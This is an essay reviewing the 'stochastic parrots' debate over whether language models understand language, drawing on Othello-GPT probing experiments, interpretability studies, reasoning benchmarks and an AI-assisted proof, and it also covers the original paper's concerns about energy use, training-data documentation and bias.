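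Shanahan wrote that when we question a model, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, and he denied that a bare model knows where Burundi is. But he doesn't think that is "all there is to it". In the journal version of *Talking About Large Language Models*, from February 2024, he says only that this is what we are asking "in an important sense". He allows that, on another level, someone who asks where Frodo went may be testing the model's knowledge of Tolkien's world. He also says he isn't recommending that people avoid words like "knowledge" altogether. Van Dijk's group cited the 2022 preprint, so they can't be blamed for missing anything he added later.

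Their evidence against Shanahan is that models represent language in ways nobody trained them to. A model can divide a sentence into phrases, and it probably stores "Amsterdam" and "The Netherlands" in a geometrical relation that helps it find the answer. Shanahan accepts that training might produce complex internal mechanisms if they help with prediction. He objects that a bare model, whatever its mechanisms, has no way to check its words against the world.

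The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Van Dijk and colleagues propose that understanding is something people attribute to others because it helps them predict behaviour, and they ask when it would make sense to attribute it to a model. Shanahan also uses Dennett to explain why it is harmless to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and he too asks when such words are appropriate. Van Dijk's group say their argument doesn't require models to "really" understand anything.

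The other paper, by the philosophers Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, opens with two quotations from Shanahan, which it presents as an explicit statement of the popular view that language models are "just next token predictors". In one, Shanahan says that many intelligent tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, wording he later regretted. The other ends at his remark that next-token prediction is enough to solve new reasoning problems. A few lines later, he says that a model couldn't do this by cutting and pasting from its training text, and that it represents an "unimaginably complex" distribution. Readers who see only the quotations would think his view much cruder than it is.

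Grzankowski and his co-authors make two arguments, one of which is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and improved it for play. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

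The other argument is that next-token prediction doesn't explain why models differ in what they do well. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, saying that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. This is right, but it doesn't count against Shanahan. In his account, a model continues a text in line with the statistics of the text it learned from, and these two models learned from different texts. He could accept the paper's conclusion that models are both next-token predictors and devices that map the connections between tokens.

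They do disagree with Shanahan about how much a model's training history matters, though neither paper makes this the subject of the dispute. On the Play-Doh argument, a history of training for approval makes a model a different kind of thing, but Shanahan argues that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. He imagines an astronomical number of human raters who start with random tokens and reward anything that looks like language. After a geological age, he suggests, they would arrive at a model comparable to one trained by prediction. If so, training for approval doesn't by itself make a model a different kind of thing.

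In his 2024 note rejecting the reductive reading, Shanahan places his article in the tradition of Wittgenstein. He distrusts philosophical claims about what a thing really is and prefers to ask how people should use words. He says it is perfectly natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist".

Attributing the reductive view to Shanahan is therefore a straw man, though an understandable one. But the reader who told Piper that all language models are next-token predictors "in all stages of production" comes close to holding that view, and Grzankowski and his co-authors could have criticized someone like that instead.

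They are careful to treat "stochastic parrots" as a separate claim. They point out that a next-word predictor might be able to use meaning, and that real parrots copy sounds rather than predict words. Their paper sets aside whether language models grasp meaning, so it is not a refutation of Bender's. But they are wrong about what is at stake. They write that if models were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how we could blame the models for biased outputs. The parrots paper traces the bias to next-token prediction itself, since a model trained to predict prejudiced text will tend to write it. It holds the people who build and release the model responsible.

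### Keeping the concerns and dropping the slogan

Lin's *Six misconceptions* avoids most of these mistakes. Lin grants that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism. He also explains that "stochastic parrots" originally stood for a broad critique of scale, the sources of training data and the harms of human-like text, and that the claim about form without meaning was only one part of it. He objects to the further step of inferring what a deployed system can do from its pretraining task. Someone can reject that inference and still share all of the critique's concerns.

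Two medical trials that Lin cites show why the deployed system needs separate study. In the first, from 2024, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Doctors in that trial were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Nobody could have worked out these results from the phrase "next-token predictor". People who point at results have reason for caution too, because nobody could tell from GPT-4's high score alone how much it would help a doctor.

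Lin is less successful on the question of meaning. He argues that next-token prediction and the lack of a body don't prove that models have no access to meaning, and that models show functional understanding, such as generalising and reasoning in several steps. But Bender and Koller were asking whether a learner can connect expressions with speakers' intents. A model's skill at reasoning may be indirect evidence about that, but Lin doesn't explain how.

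Lin also warns that calling language models mere parrots leads people to understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called for taking those risks more seriously, so on this point the slogan may work against the paper it came from.

For each rebuttal, the last column of the table gives a claim from the 2020 or 2021 paper that it leaves unanswered. Some of those claims may be false for reasons not included in the rebuttals.

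| Rebuttal | What it answers | Source claim left standing |
|---|---|---|
| People predict words too (Altman, Hinton) | Choosing words one at a time rules out understanding | A learner needs more than text to learn meaning |
| Good prediction requires understanding (Sutskever, Hinton) | Predicting text can teach only shallow word patterns | A language model has no communicative intent of its own |
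| Post-training makes chatbots more than predictors (Piper) | Companies train chatbots only to predict the next word | A model trained on undocumented web text can absorb its biases |
| Look what they can do (Piper, Kagan-Kans) | Language models can't do demanding work | Readers trust fluent text that nobody answers for |
| Prediction doesn't fully describe a model (Grzankowski and co-authors, van Dijk and colleagues) | "Just a next-token predictor" is a complete account | Training on form alone gives no access to speakers' intents |
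| The training task doesn't limit the deployed system (Lin) | A predictor can't be part of a capable system | The concerns about scale, data and harm, as Lin accepts |

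## What experiments on "parroting" have tested

Ilya Sutskever has argued that a good predictor of text must represent whatever produced the text. This theory is hard to test on language because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a web page. In a board game, however, researchers know the exact position after every move, so they can check whether a model trained only on lists of moves contains anything that corresponds to the board.

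### Reading a board from a list of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim that sequence models only memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process that produced the sequences. It cites the octopus paper among the arguments that training on sequences is inherently limiting.

Their game was Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

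Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They then trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised the games.

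Othello-GPT might still have relied on shortcuts in the order of the moves, so the researchers examined what it computes internally. At each layer, it turns the game so far into a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether a given square is black, white or empty. If it predicts well on positions held back from its training, the numbers contain information about the board. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

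*Agentic Large Language Models* points out a weakness in this result. The probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the moves in the numbers. The successful probe was a small neural network, so it could do some computing. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers, were wrong about more than 20% of squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that Othello-GPT records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" got 99.6% of squares right.

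Even a score like that needs a comparison, because much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline from simple features that record who placed each disc but ignore every later change of colour. It got 81% of squares right. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

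The "mine" and "yours" probe closed more than nine-tenths of the gap. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below its baseline of 80%, so it gave no evidence that the model encoded anything beyond where the players had put their discs.

### Changing the board inside the model

A model could contain information about the board without using it. To find out, Nanda and colleagues changed the information and watched the moves. Their linear probe associates each label on each square with a direction $p$ in the space of 512 numbers. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the model's internal state $x$:

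$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They did this at every layer, left the list of moves as it was, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, because they still fitted the real board. With the change, the average fell to 0.10.

Li and colleagues had already got a similar result with a more complicated method. They also tried boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. That result is the hardest for a sceptic to explain, because no training game contained such a position, so the model can't have looked up which moves usually follow it.

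Other networks have shown the same result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board state. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes can also recover the board state from models trained on more than one version of the rules.

The Othello experiments are good evidence, at least for a very small world, against Bender and Koller's third premise, that form alone carries too little signal. The model inferred the state of the board, which its training data never displayed. But a full list of Othello moves determines the board, while a text rarely determines what its author wanted, so the experiments don't show that a model could infer that from text.

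### Enough of the board to play

Several results suggest that Othello models track the board less faithfully than the probes imply. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the whole board. It seems to use shortcuts when the board is crowded. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an internal model of a game look sounder than it is.

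Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, whereas Li and colleagues had checked only its top-ranked move. The total is low early in the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, so a move sampled from the model at that point would be illegal about one time in 14. Cao and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to tell legal moves from illegal ones, and to tell illegal moves onto occupied squares from those that trap no opposing pieces.

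Training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 110,000 championship games, and the move it ranked highest was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a championship-trained model had learned how experts tend to play much better than it had learned the rules. The model would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid.

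In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained models to predict the labels from a few games. A model that uses the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure if it had first learned Othello and 0.71 if it had not. Learning Othello first improved the scores of four other types of network, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

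Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. When they trained models to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to do what they were originally trained to do. Probes measure what information a model holds rather than what it relies on when it learns a new task, so this finding doesn't contradict the probe results.

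Their other experiment bears directly on Sutskever's theory. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Perhaps this is unsurprising, since Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing Newton's law. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of the cause, but it is weak evidence about a language model that has also been trained on many physics textbooks.

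### A rhyme chosen before the line

People who say a chatbot writes "one word at a time" often mean that it can't look ahead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

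A writer with no plan would start the second line and look for a rhyme only when they reached the end. To see whether Claude did this, the researchers built a more readable network that imitates Claude's internal calculations. Its parts, called features, tend to become active for something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

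As in the Othello work, the researchers then altered the internal representation they had found. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line about a garden that ended in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. The words before the ending changed too, so the planned word was shaping the line before it appeared.

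"One word at a time" therefore describes how the model outputs text, but the model also prepares some of what comes after the next word. This planning fits the training task, because the middle of a line is easier to predict with some information about what comes later in the line.

The experiment shows planning over only a single line, and the readable network only approximates the real one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph models failed to look ahead on a task that required it, so training on next tokens doesn't reliably produce that ability. A target word is a plan only in the limited sense that it guides what the model writes. The experiment doesn't show that the model intended to communicate anything about a rabbit.

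### Gravity in words and in grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* provides the strongest experimental support for the parrot label. It tests whether models can recite facts about a concept without being able to use it, which is a narrower claim than the 2021 definition.

The benchmark covers 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. In the easy part, a model has to pick the concept that matches a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name blanked out. GPT-3.5 got 97% of these right and GPT-4 got 95%. Both models also wrote descriptions of the concepts, and human judges found no factual errors in them.

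The hard part replaces words with drawings on grids of coloured cells. Each question shows three pairs of grids, and in each pair the change from the first grid to the second illustrates a concept. For gravity, a block might drop from a tree to the ground. The model again picks from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The "core" questions use drawings made for the benchmark, and the "associative" ones reuse abstract puzzles that reminded the annotators of a concept.

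| | Core questions | Associative questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, given images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, given images | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 38.3% |

Three checks addressed the objection that the models simply aren't used to grids. GPT-4o was asked to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids, and it got their shapes, colours and positions right 86.7% of the time. Showing GPT-4 solved examples for other concepts didn't help, and nine examples lowered its score on a set of core questions from 41% to 33%. Two small models, Mistral and Llama 3, still scored at about the level of guessing after further training on grids, but this check is weak because both had started at that level.

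DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that part of the problem was how models interpreted the task. DeepSeek-R1 tended to look for an exact rule that would turn the first grid into the second. The associative puzzles usually have such a rule, but many of the core drawings don't. The researchers think clearer instructions might have helped.

The models still did much worse with drawings than with words, which is a good reason not to infer too much from a well-written definition. BERT's reliance on the word "not" is a reason for similar caution. But a score of 46% is well above chance, so the best of these models did recognise some concepts in drawings they could hardly have memorised. The newest systems in the table date from January 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

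### Languages with no examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) define a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntax and similar patterns account for everything a model does. They don't attribute this hypothesis to the 2021 paper, and say they are testing what people often take the phrase to imply.

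They looked for tasks where following familiar patterns leads away from the right answer. They described rules for invented languages in plain English and asked for text that followed the rules, without giving examples of the output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without a reasoning stage, and collected 50 answers from each model for each rule. They also searched eight large collections of training data for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and the models' answers. They found only one of the strings, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

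The first group of tasks tests whether models reproduce a pattern just because it appears in the prompt. Two prompts contained the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one, the model was told to write an ordinary English story anyway. In the other, it was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and that it should write a story in that language. If models just echo their prompts, both stories should contain about the same share of rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share was 0.2% in the English stories and 57% in the new-language stories.

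In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original. Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related, so following common word patterns would tend to break this rule. All five set-ups still chose less similar verbs when given the stricter prompt.

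In the third group, the models had to translate between two invented systems by combining about 15 rules. For example, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so copying the ending would change the meaning. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced the exact answer. A harder version used mostly numbers and punctuation, and no character of the correct answer appeared in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

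Zimmerman and colleagues wanted an existence proof, which needs only a few clear successes. Qwen's exact translations provide it, because no pattern in English usage would produce them. The sharp drop on the harder version also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding with ciphers that models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

Their claim to have refuted the hypothesis "even for base-model LLMs" goes further than their results support. Llama, the only base model tested, used hardly any rare pairs in the story task, and no more when the prompt asked for them than when it merely listed them. Llama did beat strings of random characters on the easier translation task, but so could a reply that copied a few endings from the prompt. It scored zero on the harder version, which was designed to rule out such copying. The evidence against the hypothesis is therefore strongest for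 models with post-training and weakest for the kind of model that the 2021 paper described.

The tasks also have some bearing on understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. GPT-4o treated the same list of letter pairs in opposite ways depending on what the user wanted. This is behavioural evidence that it can recover an intent from a text, at least when the user states it outright.

### A proof that nobody had written

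The AI-written proofs of 2026 test two blunter claims, that models only repeat their training text and that they can't do hard reasoning. The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

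Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years without finding one, so the training text contained none to repeat. Claude must have drawn on known definitions and techniques, but human mathematicians do too. Luck doesn't explain the result either, because a single invalid step would have made the check fail.

Lean accepts or rejects each proof step regardless of how convincing the surrounding text sounds, so readers did not supply the coherence in the way the parrots paper says they do with ordinary text.

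In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (January 2026), Kempt and Lavie argued that the parrot metaphor no longer fit reasoning models. But even they wrote that language models, because they work from probabilities, remain "incapable of logically valid and sound deductive reasoning". A proof in Lean is a chain of valid deductions, so that claim was out of date before the end of the year.

The proof came from a larger system rather than a bare model. The system combined a post-trained Claude, a proof checker and Alpöge's guidance on the approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore refutes claims about what chatbots and the systems built on them can do, but it doesn't show how much of that ability comes from predicting text.

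### Why the proof says nothing about intent

A defender of the 2021 paper can accept all of this and reply that the task only required manipulating linguistic form, since Lean does check a proof by applying fixed rules to strings of symbols. That position is still tenable, but if it allows that a system limited to manipulating form could prove the Riemann hypothesis, it rules out very little.

Lean checks a proof without regard to who wrote it or why, so the check is very good evidence that the proof is correct but can't show whether the writer meant anything by it. Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from a person trying to convince colleagues or from a search program with no communicative intent.

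Alpöge certainly meant something when he released the proof, but proving a harder theorem wouldn't help answer whether Claude did. Kempt and Lavie argue more generally that a difference in kind between human and machine language doesn't make the machine's worse. Equal or better results also don't show that the two are the same in kind.

### Refuted, weakened and beyond testing

Some versions of the parrot claim are universal, so one clear counterexample refutes them. The altered Othello boards refute what the LessWrong essay calls the Markovian claim, that a model can only record which tokens tend to follow others. The Riemann proof refutes "it only repeats its training text" and "it can't reason through anything hard". Milder versions remain true, since models do sometimes reproduce passages, and they lean towards likely sentences.

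The experiments weaken Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't teach meaning, but they don't refute it. Othello-GPT recovered the state of the game board from form alone, though an Othello game is far simpler than the world people write about. In early 2025 the physics grids gave good support to the charge that a model's knowledge is brittle, but success on the invented languages and in mathematics makes that charge hard to maintain as a general rule. The experiment with orbits also counts against the opposite slogan, because it showed that good prediction alone doesn't establish understanding.

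No behavioural test can refute other versions of the claim. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, complains that the debate has run for years "without a criterion either side could lose by", and proposes one based on betting. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 60% when asked one way and 50% when asked another. If those probabilities set the price of a bet on the statement, a trader could buy the bet at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, profiting whether or not the statement was true. On Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of words to the extent that no trader can make a guaranteed profit from its answers in this way.

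He tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Special training removed nearly all the inconsistencies about negated statements. But at 7 billion parameters, some of the apparent consistency arose because the models had become almost certain of nearly everything.

A model could fail this test. But someone who defines understanding in terms of speakers' intents has no reason to accept the result, because betting odds can be perfectly consistent without being an attempt to tell anyone anything. Dragonevskiy himself calls consistency necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

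Likewise, any output is compatible with the claim that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and with the claim that models lack consciousness.

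## The paper's claims about cost, data and harm since 2021

Most of the parrots paper is about energy, training data, bias and readers' trust in fluent text, which are subjects outside the debate over understanding. Two critics challenged the paper on these subjects in January 2021, two months before Bender and Gebru presented it.

### Two early replies

In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the philosopher of science Michael Lissack responded to a draft of the paper that was circulating in December 2020. He complained that it was advocacy presented as research, and that it listed harms "as if benefits did not matter". He also set out twelve assumptions that he thought a reader had to share to accept its conclusions, including that an action is fair only if it also helps the worst off and that nothing can ever offset an environmental harm.

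Lissack was right about what kind of paper it was, since Bender later called it a survey and position paper. But he wrote that presenting advocacy in this way "borders on fraud", and compared it to the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who made up his data. That comparison is unfair, because the parrots paper reports no data of its own and anyone can check the studies it cites. Some of the twelve assumptions are also much stricter than the published text, which asks researchers to weigh environmental costs and consider who gets the benefits.

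Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, endorsed most of the final version of the paper. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he objected that the size of a model doesn't cause the harms, and that the paper took one side of a political argument without acknowledging the other.

### Electricity for AI and for everything else

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Most of that electricity went to things other than chatbots, such as email, video streaming and online banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses the agency's data to estimate that AI-focused centres used 155 TWh, about a third of the total and 0.5% of the world's electricity.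 This is only a rough guide to what language models use, because the line between AI-focused centres and others is blurry and AI includes more than language models.

AI's share is growing quickly. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. In April 2026, the IEA expected it to triple by 2030, when all data centres would use about 950 TWh. Longer forecasts are much less certain. The 2035 scenarios in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) range from about 700 TWh to more than 1,700 TWh for all data centres.

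The 2021 paper's figures were for training, but it correctly suggested that running a widely used model might take far more energy. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report, quotes the report as finding that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", where inference means running a trained model. Our World in Data cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took 0.31 TWh, which is 0.2% of the energy AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

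Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at three AI companies. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Even if xAI used ten times as much energy on all its development as on the final run, that would be only 2% of AI's total energy use, though many companies are training models. All these shares are estimates, because companies rarely publish what training consumes.

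A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text query to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in ten seconds. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. He concludes that popular discussion often overstates how much AI adds to most people's energy use.

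The IEA estimates that a request to an agent that reasons before it acts takes around 50 watt-hours, more than 150 times as much as a typical chatbot query. About 340 such requests would match the average daily electricity use per person in the European Union, which is about 17,000 watt-hours including industry. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day can ignore the energy, but a programmer who keeps several agents running may not be able to. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, explains that the forecast growth depends on uses like these, because today's data centres could already generate more simple text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

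### Efficiency, benefits and who pays

Lissack objected that the draft ignored improvements in efficiency, which he expected to reduce the environmental impact. The published version discusses smaller models and more efficient training. He was right about the improvements, since the IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year recently. But total energy use has still risen because more people use AI and give it harder tasks.

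His complaint about missing benefits has held up better. Whether 155 TWh is too much depends partly on what people got for it, and ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. But the number of users measures demand rather than benefit, and it doesn't answer the paper's question about whether the people who bear the costs are the ones who benefit.

The paper illustrated that question with the Maldives and Sudan, where people suffer from a changing climate. AI's contribution to climate change is still small, since data centres of all kinds produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double by 2035 to around 350 million tonnes, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

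The clearest harm so far has been local air pollution. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung diseases, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. This supports the paper's general point that the harm can fall on people who had no say, although those affected lived near the data centre rather than on distant islands.

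The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States rose 76% between early 2025 and early 2026, and an independent market monitor found that data centres contributed up to a quarter of that rise. Some analysts blame poor forecasts of demand instead. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in Virginia and other states with many data centres often rose less than the national average.

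### Whether size is to blame

Goldberg wrote that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size". A small model can be inefficient, and developers can train it on unchecked text. Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's table, was more efficient to run than some smaller ones because of its design. He worried mainly that if people blame size, they may conclude that small models are safe.

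Gebru replied on social media that she and her co-authors counted the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered that even by that definition, the paper shows only that large datasets don't guarantee diversity or quality, not that they are bad in themselves.

Goldberg overlooked the paper's strongest argument about size, which is that a dataset can grow too large to document afterwards. The paper calls this "documentation debt". One commenter on Goldberg's piece made a similar argument about models. If a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out how it did so, but a model that needs many expensive processors to run is hard to study at all.

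The later evidence on energy is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that growth in model size has outweighed efficiency gains, and that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Size therefore appears to be a large part of the problem, but what people ask a model to do also matters a great deal. The agency's estimates for agents range from 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to about 50 for one with reasoning.

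Goldberg's practical warning still holds. A model small enough to run on a laptop uses little power, but it may have been trained on the same unexamined web pages as a large one.

### What nobody can check about the training data

Gehman and colleagues, whose study the parrots paper cites, examined GPT-2's training data and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. They had access to that data, but OpenAI had not released the training data for GPT-3, a newer and much larger model, so outsiders couldn't check it in the same way. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that harm from undocumented data continues "without recourse" because nobody can trace a problem to its source.

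The paper's remedy, to collect only as much text as one can document, has become harder to follow. Pretraining now commonly uses at least 5 trillion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 95,000 years to read that much. The paper doesn't say exactly how much documentation is enough. If a person must look at every page, the rule excludes every large model. But developers could record where the text came from, what their filters removed and what random samples contain without reading everything.

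Lissack objected to the paper's remedy, careful selection of data, because whoever selects the data can leave out words and ideas they dislike. He gave the example of a curated model that monitors scientists' discussions and blocks forbidden terms. The published version of the paper makes a similar complaint about the list of "bad words", which it says is likely to weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. The disagreement is over whether careful selection would be any better. Documentation would help to settle that, because others could then see what the filters had removed.

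Documentation also matters for the dispute about parroting, because researchers have to search the text a model learned from to show that it didn't copy an answer. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections for their invented languages, but such a search is conclusive only for a model whose training data are among those collections. People who want to prove that models do more than repeat therefore have their own reason to ask for the openness that the parrots paper recommended.

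### Bias and the political objection

Most of the paper's evidence of bias came from models that had not been trained to act as assistants. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and texts about mental illness in its training data mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. BERT and GPT-2 also showed more bias against people in two marginalised groups than one would expect from adding up the bias against each group.

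Goldberg didn't dispute these findings. He asked whether a model should reflect language as people use it or the world as somebody thinks it should be. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. A historian who studies prejudice in old newspapers wants a model that has learned that prejudice, and a novelist may want a character who swears. Goldberg thought developers should often deal with offensive language in the finished application rather than in the model.

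Several readers replied that the paper doesn't propose to remove such words from every model. One pointed out that its section on harms is full of conditions, such as what follows if a model produces abusive text that people then read. Another said that some of the paper's authors had raised Goldberg's objections in earlier work. The next day, Goldberg added a note accepting that he and the paper's authors could easily agree if the section was only meant as advice to careful users.

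He also exaggerated when he said the paper never hints at a political disagreement. In its discussion of bias, it calls any attempt to build a definition of inappropriate sexual language into software "necessarily political", because any such definition will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'. But the paper does little to defend its own choices, so it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't already share them.

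Post-training has since made Goldberg's distinction more practical. A company can keep a base model that has learned slurs and train an assistant from it that rarely uses them. The paper briefly suggested something similar, that further training might keep a model up to date with changing social views, but only if developers chose the new data carefully and tested the result.

When human raters reject openly racist answers, training makes such answers less likely. The assistant isn't necessarily less biased, because a subtler preference may survive if the raters miss it or share it. To find out what post-training changed, researchers would have to compare a base model with the assistant made from it on the same task, such as ranking job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Even then, they would learn only about the groups they had thought to test, as the paper warned. Goldberg's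 question about who decides what counts as offensive also remains. In practice, the company and the raters it hires now decide.

### Trust in fluent text and working code

Even Lissack accepted the warning about fluent text, writing that it is dangerous to let GPT-3's paragraphs pass for "coherent thought" and that the public needs continual reminders of the difference. He also credited the paper with raising important questions about ever larger models and the field's reliance on leaderboards, though he thought its arguments were one-sided.

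Blake Lemoine's belief in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient is an extreme example of what the paper warned about, but we can't infer from one engineer's reaction how most people interpret chatbots. People can also trust a model too little. In the 2024 trial Lin described, GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who could consult it. The trial didn't measure trust, but if the doctors had accepted whatever fluent text it gave them, their scores should have been closer to GPT-4's.

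Salvaggio extends the warning to code. He argues that an agent that writes a program and keeps rewriting it until it runs can mislead people, even though they have good reason to trust it, since a program either works or doesn't. In one of his examples, a budgeting program works for the single man who asked for it, but a fixed number in the code leads to overdraft fees for a single mother who uses it. In another, a small town's software for scheduling rubbish collection sends residents' requests to a file that it deletes every night.

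These examples are invented, but ordinary software has the same problem. Running a program is a better check than reading a fluent paragraph, yet it catches only the errors somebody thought to test for. The risk also grows as agents improve, since people are less likely to test a program if the last fifty worked.

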